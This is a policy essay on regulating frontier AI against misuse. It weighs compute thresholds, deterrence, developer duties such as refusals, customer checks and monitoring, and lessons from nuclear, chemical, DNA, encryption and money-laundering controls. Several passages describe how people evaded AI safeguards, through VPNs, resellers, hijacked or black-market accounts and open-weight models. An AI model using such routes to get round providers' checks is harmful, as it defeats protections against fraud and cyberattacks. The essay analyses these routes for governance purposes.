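The number of users is a measure of how many people a faulty model could affect. The EU can take into account whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. Officials would need reliable usage figures, which the developer of an open-weight model may not have. User numbers are a poor guide to misuse, because one malicious user may be enough to cause great harm. They are also no help in assessing a model that a company uses only internally.

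Someone other than the developer should be able to check whichever measure a law uses. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a law can fail when companies decide for themselves whether it covers them, and cite an earlier AI rule in New York as an example.

EU law presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, but the Commission can also designate a model below that level because of its abilities or reach, and a scientific panel can alert it to models that the threshold misses. The erosion of the threshold therefore does less damage in Europe than it would under a law that relied on compute alone. However, the Commission can only designate models it has noticed. Caputo expects officials with limited staff to rely heavily on the compute threshold in practice, because they would otherwise have to work out which of a growing number of general-purpose models deserve a closer look.

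## Can rules deter people who intend to misuse AI?

Tracking chips will not help a government find a criminal who only wants to use a capable model. That person needs only an account with an AI company, a downloaded model or somebody else's password, not a data centre. According to the argument from malicious actors, rules therefore burden only the people who obey them.

This argument conflates the claim that the threat of punishment will not deter people who intend serious harm with the claim that duties placed on other people will not hinder them. The second claim does not follow from the first. Someone desperate for a drug may not care that buying it without a prescription is illegal, but still has to get past a pharmacist who does not want to lose a licence.

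### What makes punishment work

Criminals in general respond to the law. Durlauf and Nagin reviewed the research on crime and found "overwhelming evidence" that sanctions can deter it. They saw little evidence that harsher sentences deter much, but very substantial evidence that more certain punishment does.

The criminologist Daniel Nagin's *Deterrence* (2013), a review for economists, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people, rather than the severity of the punishment. It reports that changes in police presence consistently affect crime, while lengthening already long sentences has at most a modest effect. The psychologist Tom Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment as the strongest deterrent, followed by its speed and then its severity.

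Even draconian penalties are ineffective if offenders think they have only a slim chance of being caught, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence*. So offenders apparently don't respond only to the expected penalty. If they did, doubling the sentence would deter them as much as doubling the chance of capture. For an offender with a 1% chance of being caught and a ten-year sentence, either change would raise the expected penalty from about 36 days to 73.

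Most of this research concerns police, prisons and the death penalty, so applying it to hackers and intelligence services takes some guesswork. Still, it suggests that doubling the sentence for AI-assisted crime would achieve little if the police could seldom identify the offender.

### Why AI-assisted crime is hard to punish

Identifying the offender in a computer crime, which security specialists call attribution, was difficult long before AI, and some ways of accessing a model make it harder. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with any AI company. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but Russian operators reached ChatGPT through VPNs, services that disguise a user's location.

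Resellers can also make misuse harder to trace. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. The American companies ban the use of their models in China, so the resellers forward each customer's request through accounts registered abroad. An AI company that investigates a suspicious request may therefore trace it only as far as the reseller.

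Police may be unable to arrest even a firmly identified suspect who works for a foreign government and stays in that country. States can respond with sanctions or retaliation, but they also need to know whom to blame. No penalty will deter an attacker who expects to die. Punishment would also come too late to be much use after the worst harms.

People who use a company's model leave a record of their requests, which helps investigators, and some are careless about what they type. Russian operatives used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, which exposed influence campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, as Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. A company that monitors its accounts can make it more likely that people who misuse its model are caught, which is what matters most for deterrence.

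The same research gives legislators a reason to focus on companies. Frontier developers are few, easy to find and keen to stay in business. A regulator with access to their records could have a very high chance of catching a company that neglects its duties, but no police force could promise that for anonymous hackers.

### Four duties that could hinder misuse

Lawyers call a firm a gatekeeper when it can withhold something a wrongdoer needs. Frontier developers could have four kinds of gatekeeping duty, each with a different weakness.

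Safeguards in the model, such as trained refusals and filters, stop some misuse. IT Brew (2025) reported that ChatGPT's models refused "clearly malicious" requests from accounts linked to Russian-speaking criminals who were trying to develop malware.

Many requests don't make the user's intent clear. The owner of a program and a thief may both ask a model to look for flaws in it. Anderljung and colleagues noted in 2023 that a developer often cannot see the context needed to tell them apart, and that people had found ways around models' refusals. The complaint about burdening honest people has some force here, since a model that refused every request about software flaws would also refuse the engineers trying to fix them.

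Checks on customers can reduce that burden. A developer could offer the public a version that declines risky security work and reserve the full version for customers whose identity and purpose it has verified. Anderljung and colleagues proposed matching the terms of release to the assessed risk in this way, with options ranging from unrestricted release to no release.

A check at sign-up does not help if criminals take over the account later. Google's threat researchers and its security firm Mandiant have warned that criminals are hijacking businesses' paid access to models, sometimes running up more than $100,000 in charges in a single day (Sugue, 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*). In these cases, the verified customer is the victim. The developer would have to keep watching for unusual use, and could limit how much an account may spend before someone confirms the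 charges.

Monitoring and account bans are meant to catch people who get past the first two barriers. The black market gives some idea of how well they work. In an interview with the *Financial Times*, John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, described sellers offering access to leading models at discounts of up to 97%, according to Long Yue's report *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*. At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company bans the account.

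This suggests that companies ban accounts often enough for buyers to want a guarantee, but not often enough to make the guarantee expensive. If bans had made access scarce, buyers would have to pay a premium. However, a buyer who uses a stolen or resold Claude or ChatGPT account avoids the check on customers but still faces the model's refusals and the developer's monitoring.

Anyone who steals the weights escapes all of these controls, so the first three duties depend on how well the developer protects its files. Anderljung and colleagues expected theft attempts to become more sophisticated as models grew more valuable, and suggested requiring high cybersecurity standards.

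Security is attractive to regulate because inspectors can examine a company's defences before anyone breaks in, and strict security causes ordinary users little inconvenience. It is also the area where a hostile state is most dangerous, because defences that keep out ordinary criminals may not stop an intelligence service with plenty of money, patience and perhaps an agent inside the company.

### How much partial control helps

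None of these duties will stop everyone, so whether they are worthwhile depends partly on how many dangerous people they do stop. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate this.

Suppose that 1,000 people or groups are capable of causing a disaster with AI, and that each has a 0.1% chance of doing so over some period. If they act independently, the chance of at least one disaster is:

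1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance for each actor and n is the number of actors. With 1,000 actors:

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

If controls leave only 100 of them capable:

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 10%

| Capable actors | Chance for each | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | more than 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 10% |
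| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |

The controls would have removed more than four-fifths of the risk, even though 100 people would still have got through.

A 10% chance of disaster is still far too high if the disaster could kill millions of people. And if each actor's 0.1% chance is per year, and the same 100 actors remain capable for ten years, the cumulative chance climbs back to 63%, which means the controls have mostly delayed the danger.

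How much rules help also depends on how many actors could cause a disaster at the start. With 10,000 of them, a disaster is almost certain even if rules stop half. Controls on a dangerous ability therefore do the most good while few people have it, which is an argument for applying them early.

The example overstates the benefit of the controls because it assumes that the people they stop are as dangerous as the people they miss. The most determined and best-funded attackers are the most likely to get through. Suppose that 100 of the original 1,000 actors each have a 0.9% chance of causing a disaster, while the other 900 each have about a 0.01% chance. The total risk is still about 63%. If the controls stop the 900 and miss the 100, the risk falls only to about 60%.

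The calculation also assumes that each actor's chance of success is independent of the others'. A single theft of model weights could make hundreds of them capable at once. But one failed attack might alert defenders and make all the others less likely to succeed.

More ordinary misuse, such as fraud or data theft, happens so often that the number of attacks and the damage they do are more useful measures than the chance of at least one case. If all attacks did equal damage, a rule that stopped a third of them would prevent a third of the damage, however many attackers remained.

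### Influence campaigns

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one Russian and one Iranian. Antoniuk (2026) describes both campaigns in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They recruited local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for and who seem to have written much of what the centre published. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread far enough to prompt official denials. However, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that in most cases OpenAI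 saw the operators writing internal reports rather than campaign material. It adds that the company shared information on both campaigns with the authorities.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish articles under those names and pitch them to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets. The operators' social media comments attracted little attention, but one of the outlets had almost two million followers on Facebook.

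The safeguards did not prevent either campaign. OpenAI's ban on Russian users failed because the operators disguised their location, and a request to improve an article about foreign policy gives little reason for refusal. Monitoring found the operators, but slowly. The earliest Iranian article that OpenAI identified dates from July 2025, about 15 months before it announced the bans. By Tyler's ranking, that delay weakens whatever deterrent effect exposure has.

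The bans probably did not hinder the operators much, either. OpenAI said the campaigns "closely resembled" complex operations from before the age of AI, with AI making some of the work easier. Operators who lose their accounts can do that work by hand or use another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described a probably Russian operation that had returned after earlier action against it and was writing video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. OpenAI's 2026 report of the same name again found that such groups may use different models at different stages of their work.

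The main achievement in October was therefore to record and publicize the misuse. Editors can now check unknown contributors' identities more carefully, and governments know more about who is behind the campaigns. But a company can report only the operators it catches, so we cannot tell from these cases what share it misses. A law could at least require developers to tell the authorities and one another about the groups they ban.

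### Cyberattacks

The evidence on hacking is more worrying. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers were using software originally designed to test an organisation's defences, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API is the connection through which one program sends requests to another, in this case to a company's model.)

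This looks like displacement, since the attackers avoided the leading AI companies' official channels. But safeguards may not have been the reason, because open models and stolen access are also cheap, and the agency listed low cost among the attractions. Either way, the companies' refusals and customer checks did not stop attackers from finding a model that was good enough.

The AI tools did not need to be very good to help attackers. The agency said that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The tools worked faster, searched more thoroughly, adjusted after failures and could run without breaks. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly predicts that AI will increase the speed and scale of hostile activity without fundamentally changing its goals.

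Japan's figures suggest how large the increase may be. Companies there must report breaches of personal data to the privacy regulator within three to five days of discovering them. The regulator received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). It received 303 in September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily average therefore rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in October.

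Nobody has established how much of this AI caused. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches "are thought" to have involved AI tools. One attack on a cloud provider may produce many reports, because it can affect many customers, but the figures also leave out financial and telecommunications firms, which makes the total too low. The timing fits the British account of a rise since September. But the published totals count only breaches that companies notice, and they do not show which models the attackers used, so they cannot show whether any developer's safeguards stopped an attack or sent the attacker elsewhere.

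To judge whether safeguards work, regulators will need more data on how attackers get access to AI. Investigators could record, whenever they can find out, whether an attacker used an open model, a stolen account or an ordinary subscription. If the share of attacks through ordinary subscriptions fell but the total number of attacks did not, that would suggest attackers had switched to other means of access. If both fell, that would be better evidence that the safeguards work, though other defences might also have contributed.

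Requiring potential victims to follow good security practice would probably do more good against the attacks seen so far than placing further duties on frontier developers. The NCSC said that such practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, and that current tools are noisy enough to detect easily, although future ones may not be. Better defences can also create what strategists call deterrence by denial, in which even an attacker who does not fear prison may avoid a target because the attack will probably fail.

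AI can help with those defences. Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, said in a speech on November 3 that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But one of the agency's senior technical officials expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems are not yet reliable enough.

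Restrictions on frontier models matter more when a new model can do something that ordinary attackers cannot. Raschka estimates that the best open-weight model is about three months behind the frontier. If a developer released a model with a new hacking ability only to people who maintain widely used software, those maintainers would have about three months to find and fix flaws before a comparable open model appeared. They would have less time if someone stole the weights, and organisations that were slow to install the fixes would remain exposed.

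## Have governments kept other dangerous technologies from people who wanted them?

Restrictions on a frontier model help most while its dangerous abilities are scarce. Governments have tried to keep other technologies scarce, including nuclear and chemical weapons, made-to-order DNA and strong encryption, with widely varying success.

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compares the histories of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer concludes that none is a complete model for AI, and that the best one to borrow from depends on how much it costs to enter the AI field, whether AI relies on physical assets that officials can control, and whether the people involved agree about the danger.

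If AI turns out to be plainly dangerous, expensive and dependent on physical resources, something like nuclear governance might work. If it poses little risk, governments could fund research and leave standards to private engineers, as they did with the early internet. For AI that is dangerous but cheap to develop, Vermeer prefers shared norms like those in genetic engineering and warns against repeating the controls on encryption.

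Genetic engineering is a better test of whether governments can withhold a technology than the internet, which the US government wanted to spread. In the 1970s leading biologists feared that altered microbes might cause cancer and called for a worldwide pause on certain experiments. About 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on rules for resuming the work. Vermeer counts this as a success.

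The conference succeeded among scientists who wanted to cooperate. Five Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly building a biological weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Norms failed again in 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, in breach of Chinese regulations. Other researchers knew about the work and did not stop it. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

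### Nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s, President Kennedy predicted that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. By Vermeer's count, only ten countries have ever acquired them, though dozens could have. One of the ten, South Africa, dismantled its weapons. The other nine had about 12,187 warheads in total in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

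Kennedy's forecast is weak evidence of what would have happened without controls, because many countries never wanted a nuclear bomb, could not afford one or relied on an American promise of protection.

Nuclear controls centre on material because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to produce. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. Inspectors measure it, compare the amount with the state's records, and put seals and cameras on the stores.

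At first the inspectors looked mainly at what a government had declared. In the 1980s they regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre while Iraqi scientists secretly worked to enrich uranium, some of them in other buildings on the same site. Inspectors learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In 1997 the agency adopted a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and swab for traces of nuclear material, but only in states that accept it.

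Libya bought enrichment equipment and a bomb design from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had obtained centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands. American and British intelligence agencies were watching the network, and in October 2003 they had a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts diverted to Italy. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme two months later.

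North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992, inspectors' samples indicated that it had produced more plutonium than it admitted. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and SIPRI estimates that it may now have about 60 warheads. Inspectors had missed Iraq's programme. They detected North Korea's early, but other governments still found no acceptable way to stop it.

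As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever obtained a nuclear weapon. But the controls on states may be weakening. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document at their 2026 review conference, as they had at the previous two.

### Chemical weapons

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how much a group's ability to obtain a weapon depends on the technology. It looked for uranium in Australia without success, and its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin caused no known casualties. With the same money and intentions, it succeeded only with the nerve agent sarin, which was the easiest of these weapons to make. In 1995 its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people.

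The Chemical Weapons Convention has banned chemical weapons since 1997 and has 193 members. In July 2023 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which employs the treaty's inspectors, confirmed that members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes they had declared (OPCW, 2023). Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the treaty.

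Those totals cover only what governments declared. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed about 1,400 people. It told inspectors it had chemical weapons at 26 locations (Associated Press, 2026). Its forces used sarin again in Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and an attack on Douma in 2018 involved chlorine (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). Chlorine is especially hard to control because water companies around the world use it as a disinfectant.

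The inspectors had suspected for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but they could not prove what was missing until Bashar al-Assad's government fell in 2024. The new government arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, some of the type used at Ghouta. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported that by September Syria had destroyed at least 42 of the bombs, the first such destruction there since 2014. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts that anyone will ever compile a fully accurate list.

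The treaty therefore failed to prevent chemical attacks, even by a member under inspection. It probably still reduced the risk a great deal, because inspectors watched the destruction of weapons that could otherwise have been fired or stolen.

### Synthetic DNA

Biologists routinely send DNA sequences to companies that make the DNA to order. NSCEB's *Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), written for a US commission on biotechnology, describes how these companies can screen orders. The company, or a contractor, checks the sequence for signs of danger and then checks the customer. If both pass, the company makes and ships the DNA. Otherwise it refuses the order and may alert the authorities.

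The think tank IFP considers synthetic DNA the best chokepoint against engineered pandemics, because almost every route to making a suitable pathogen depends on it and few companies can supply complex orders. It estimates that about 80% of commercial providers would have to screen orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. That can be enough if buyers don't know which providers skip screening. A malicious buyer who picked a provider at random would then be screened about four times out of five, though one who knew which providers don't screen could avoid the check.

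Most governments have left DNA synthesis screening to the companies that sell the DNA. A US framework that took effect in October 2024 required anyone receiving federal research money to buy from providers that attested to screening, according to EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that a newer policy also covers only federally funded science, and that Congress would have to pass a law to cover everyone else. The industry and members of both parties want a law, according to Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Hopkins suggests that an American requirement could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign providers want American customers.

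One argument for a law is that voluntary screening has performed badly. In October 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for DNA fragments from the virus that caused the 1918 flu pandemic. In *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, Kevin Esvelt, who leads the laboratory, called the fragments "surprisingly easy" to obtain. The researchers concluded that nearly all the screening practices then in use had failed, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. A commentary in DC Journal reports that screening failed at 36 of 38 providers, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to an industry consortium for screening.

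A buyer would still have needed considerable laboratory skill to do harm with the fragments, and some providers may have improved their checks since. But almost all of the consortium's members failed to catch the orders despite having promised to screen, so a law that only required screening might achieve little unless someone kept testing whether the screening worked.

AI may also make screening harder. Koonin warns that biological AI models could help people design dangerous sequences that aren't in existing databases. Leading AI executives have signed an open letter calling for stricter rules on DNA orders, but Koonin notes that the letter doesn't say whether such rules should apply to AI companies.

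### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s it was almost entirely a government business. Academic researchers then invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared it would no longer be able to read them.

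The agency first tried to stop public funding of the research and warned organisers that a conference might break arms-export law. After Congress held hearings on its conduct, it began talking to academics instead. The two sides agreed on a limited security review, which worked for a while. Vermeer blames the later failure largely on the loss of that consensus as businesses came to depend on encryption and felt shut out of the decisions.

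By the 1990s, American law treated encryption products as munitions. A company could not export strong encryption unless the product provided a spare key for authorised access, so many companies sold weaker versions abroad, often with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for ordinary computers to search. In January 1997, a graduate student at Berkeley found such a key in three and a half hours using about 250 university computers.

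Export rules failed to keep strong encryption from people abroad. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread around the world. The rules covered software but not printed books, so supporters later published the code on paper, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into computers.

The US government had given up most of its controls on encryption by 2000. American software companies had been losing sales to foreign competitors that faced no such limits, and banks and online shops needed strong encryption to do business. In 1996 a National Research Council panel concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. The same year, a federal court in California ruled that source code counts as speech under the Constitution, which put the legal basis for the controls in doubt.

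Vermeer thinks the controls very likely slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users got it anyway, and these may have been the people who worried the NSA most. The controls also did lasting damage. Engineers had built the weak export option into common standards, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force some secure connections to use it.

### Criminal money

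Egan and Heim modeled their proposed know-your-customer rules for cloud companies on banks' checks against money laundering. Banks must check who their customers are, watch for unusual payments, and report suspicious ones. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

Authorities seize very little criminal money. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities worldwide seized or froze much less than 1% of laundered proceeds, probably about 0.2%, or roughly $3 billion. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that European authorities froze or seized 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and confiscated 1.1%. The researcher Ronald Pol argued in 2020 that anti-money-laundering policy deprives criminals of less than 0.1% of their finances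 and costs businesses more than a hundred times what governments recover.

All these estimates are rough, because nobody knows how much criminals earn. Seizures also understate what the checks achieve, since some criminals may avoid banks or pay a professional to disguise their money, and bank records help prosecutors convict others. But even if the checks stopped ten times as much as the UN estimates, 98% of the money would still get through.

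A money launderer turned away by one bank can try thousands of others, or use cash, property, false invoices or cryptocurrency. Banks also earn fees from the customers they are supposed to refuse. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion, after laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

### How well the three conditions explain the results

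| Case | Chokepoint | Number of actors | Ease of copying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Dozens of capable states | Designs leak, but nobody can copy the material | Ten states have acquired them |
| Chemical weapons | Stockpiles and ingredients | 193 treaty members, thousands of chemical plants | Moderate, and some ingredients are everyday products | Members destroyed all declared stocks, but Syria hid some and attacks continued |
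| Synthetic DNA | Companies that make it to order | Dozens of providers | Sequences copy easily, but making DNA takes equipment | 36 of 38 providers filled test orders |
| Encryption | Exports of software | Anyone who could program | Very easy | Spread slowed, but motivated users got it |
| Criminal money | Banks | Thousands of banks | Not applicable, but money changes form easily | Authorities seize perhaps 0.2% |

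Vermeer's conditions explain the nuclear and encryption cases well. A nuclear bomb is expensive, requires a rare material and frightens almost everyone. Encryption was cheap and consisted of information, and much of the public thought it did more good than harm.

The conditions explain the other cases less well. Nearly every state agreed to ban chemical weapons, and Assad's government used them anyway. Synthetic DNA is a physical product with few suppliers and an obvious danger, but the suppliers' checks still did not work. Governments broadly agree on the need to fight money laundering, and banks are easy to find, yet most laundered money gets through.

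These results may also depend partly on whether a wrongdoer can easily go around the chokepoint, as launderers do, and whether anyone regularly checks the companies and governments that guard it. Both conditions matter for AI, where training a frontier model, selling access to it and publishing its weights raise quite different problems.

### Frontier training and the nuclear comparison

Training frontier AI models most resembles the nuclear case because it costs billions of dollars and depends on chips from very few manufacturers. People have long disagreed about whether the comparison helps or misleads.

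*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison usually object that a nuclear weapon has one purpose while AI has thousands, that private companies lead AI development, and that software is hard to inspect. No event has created agreement about AI's danger the way the bombing of Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

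Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two things differ. Researchers have drawn concepts such as deterrence from nuclear history to think about rivalry between states. That history also makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously, because governments once seriously discussed placing all dangerous nuclear work under international control. And because Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, an AI developer that plans to do its safety work just before a breakthrough should not count on secrecy to keep its lead.

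Koonin also finds the comparison instructive because it "breaks down where it matters most". Nobody can download weapons-grade uranium the way they can download a model's weights. Koonin would instead take the narrower prohibitions of the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent, and considers DNA screening a good template for rules on a few extreme uses of AI, such as designing biological weapons.

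The two disagree less than it appears. Hatz defends the study of nuclear history, but much of the work in the review warns against copying nuclear institutions. The literature is divided on whether governments could control chips as they control uranium. Mauricio Baker, in a 2023 study of arms control that Hatz covers, argues that inspection could become manageable if governments concentrated on chips and prepared the methods early. Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on computing power, concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

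The history of nuclear control was less tidy than the critics sometimes suggest. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues that nuclear technology did not come with a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses (Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*). Most proliferation crises were disputes over where that line lay. Several designers of the early controls doubted that they could stop the bomb from spreading at all, and governments took more than a decade after the war to create the IAEA. They adopted the measures that enough states would accept, which were not always the most reliable.

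A more serious difference is that chips lose their importance as a controlled input faster than nuclear material does. For decades, the IAEA has used roughly the same figures for the amount of material that could make a bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. But the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling as training becomes more efficient.

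Nuclear technology has had a milder version of this problem. Centrifuges use about a fiftieth of the electricity of the older enrichment method, so countries could hide centrifuge plants more easily. But that change took decades and happened mostly once.

Controls on frontier training could therefore delay new developers, as nuclear controls did, but probably for less time. They will be least effective against states, which have defeated the nuclear and chemical controls more often than anyone else.

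### Paid access

Selling access to a model resembles selling DNA, because in both cases the company can examine a request and the person making it, and can refuse. An AI company has the advantage of being able to see a customer's earlier requests and stop serving an account at any moment, whereas a DNA provider cannot recall a package it has shipped. Frontier access also has only three original sellers, compared with dozens of DNA providers.

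On the other hand, a DNA provider has time to examine a doubtful order before making anything, while AI customers expect an answer in seconds. A dangerous DNA sequence is also easier to define than a dangerous question. The rarest and most extreme AI requests are the most like DNA orders, so Koonin's template fits them better than it fits ordinary fraud or hacking.

The MIT experiment suggests that a regulator could test AI companies' safeguards by sending disguised requests without warning and publishing how many the companies catch, instead of relying on the companies' own descriptions. Testing all the leading companies would be fairly cheap because there are few of them.

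As in banking, customers can evade AI companies' checks when they have alternatives. Some use stolen or resold accounts, much as launderers use other people's bank accounts, and others turn to an open-weight model. IFP's 80% figure for DNA has no established counterpart in AI. Malicious customers can easily find models that lack effective checks, because developers announce their open-weight releases. Strict checks by the leading companies therefore restrict access only to abilities that no open-weight model has yet.

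### Downloaded weights

Controlling a model's weights after a developer has published them is much like controlling encryption software in the 1990s, because nobody can recall the copies. Vermeer makes this comparison and advises policymakers to be wary of any plan that depends substantially on restricting the distribution of software or model weights.

That advice is sound for weights already in circulation but less persuasive for weights that a company still keeps private. PGP took only one programmer to write and one release to spread. A frontier model's weights start out private, at a company that officials can find, so security rules can delay their spread.

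The comparison with encryption also has limits once a model is public. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, so withholding it left honest users less secure, which is one reason the controls lost support. Open-weight models help both defenders and attackers, and the balance may differ by ability. The largest models also need expensive hardware to run at useful speed, whereas PGP ran on an ordinary home computer. So a government that cannot recall a model's files may still have some influence over the companies that host them and the data centres where people run them.

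## What can regulation do once a model's weights are public?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot monitor how people use them, keep the safeguards in place or recall the copies. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, this loss of control is permanent. Most duties that governments place on developers rest on the assumption that the developer still controls the model. This makes open-weight release the hardest case for regulation, and how much the problem matters depends on how capable the open models are.

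### How far open models trail the frontier

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. France's Mistral and America's Amazon also publish weights, and OpenAI and Google have done so for some of their smaller models.

Most estimates of the gap fall between three and ten months. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open models were an average of four months behind on its general index. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. On hacking, AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in July, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this gap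 has "broadly held".

| Source | Open model | Ability tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| CAISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
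| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | 5 months, counted to the release of its weights |

Estimates of how far open models lag differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. This is probably because developers can prepare their models for public tests, or accidentally train on the questions. The shortest estimates may therefore understate the gap.

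The hacking results are more relevant to misuse than a general average, but they don't cover biology. The evidence on biology is thinner, although CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it used for comparison.

### Time to prepare

The gap gives society some warning. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) calls it an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments know what malicious people will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

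Any given level of AI ability keeps getting cheaper to match, which also erodes fixed compute thresholds. Toner argues that a government trying to keep that ability from terrorists therefore has to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to worry about anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Permanent restriction would become steadily more intrusive and less effective.

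Toner would use the time to build defensive software with the best models, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, monitor disease and help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* had already urged more attention to such adaptation in 2024, as a complement to controls on the models.

Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of an ability or by forecasting it earlier. In simplified form:

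months of exposure = months defence takes − (gap + months of advance warning)

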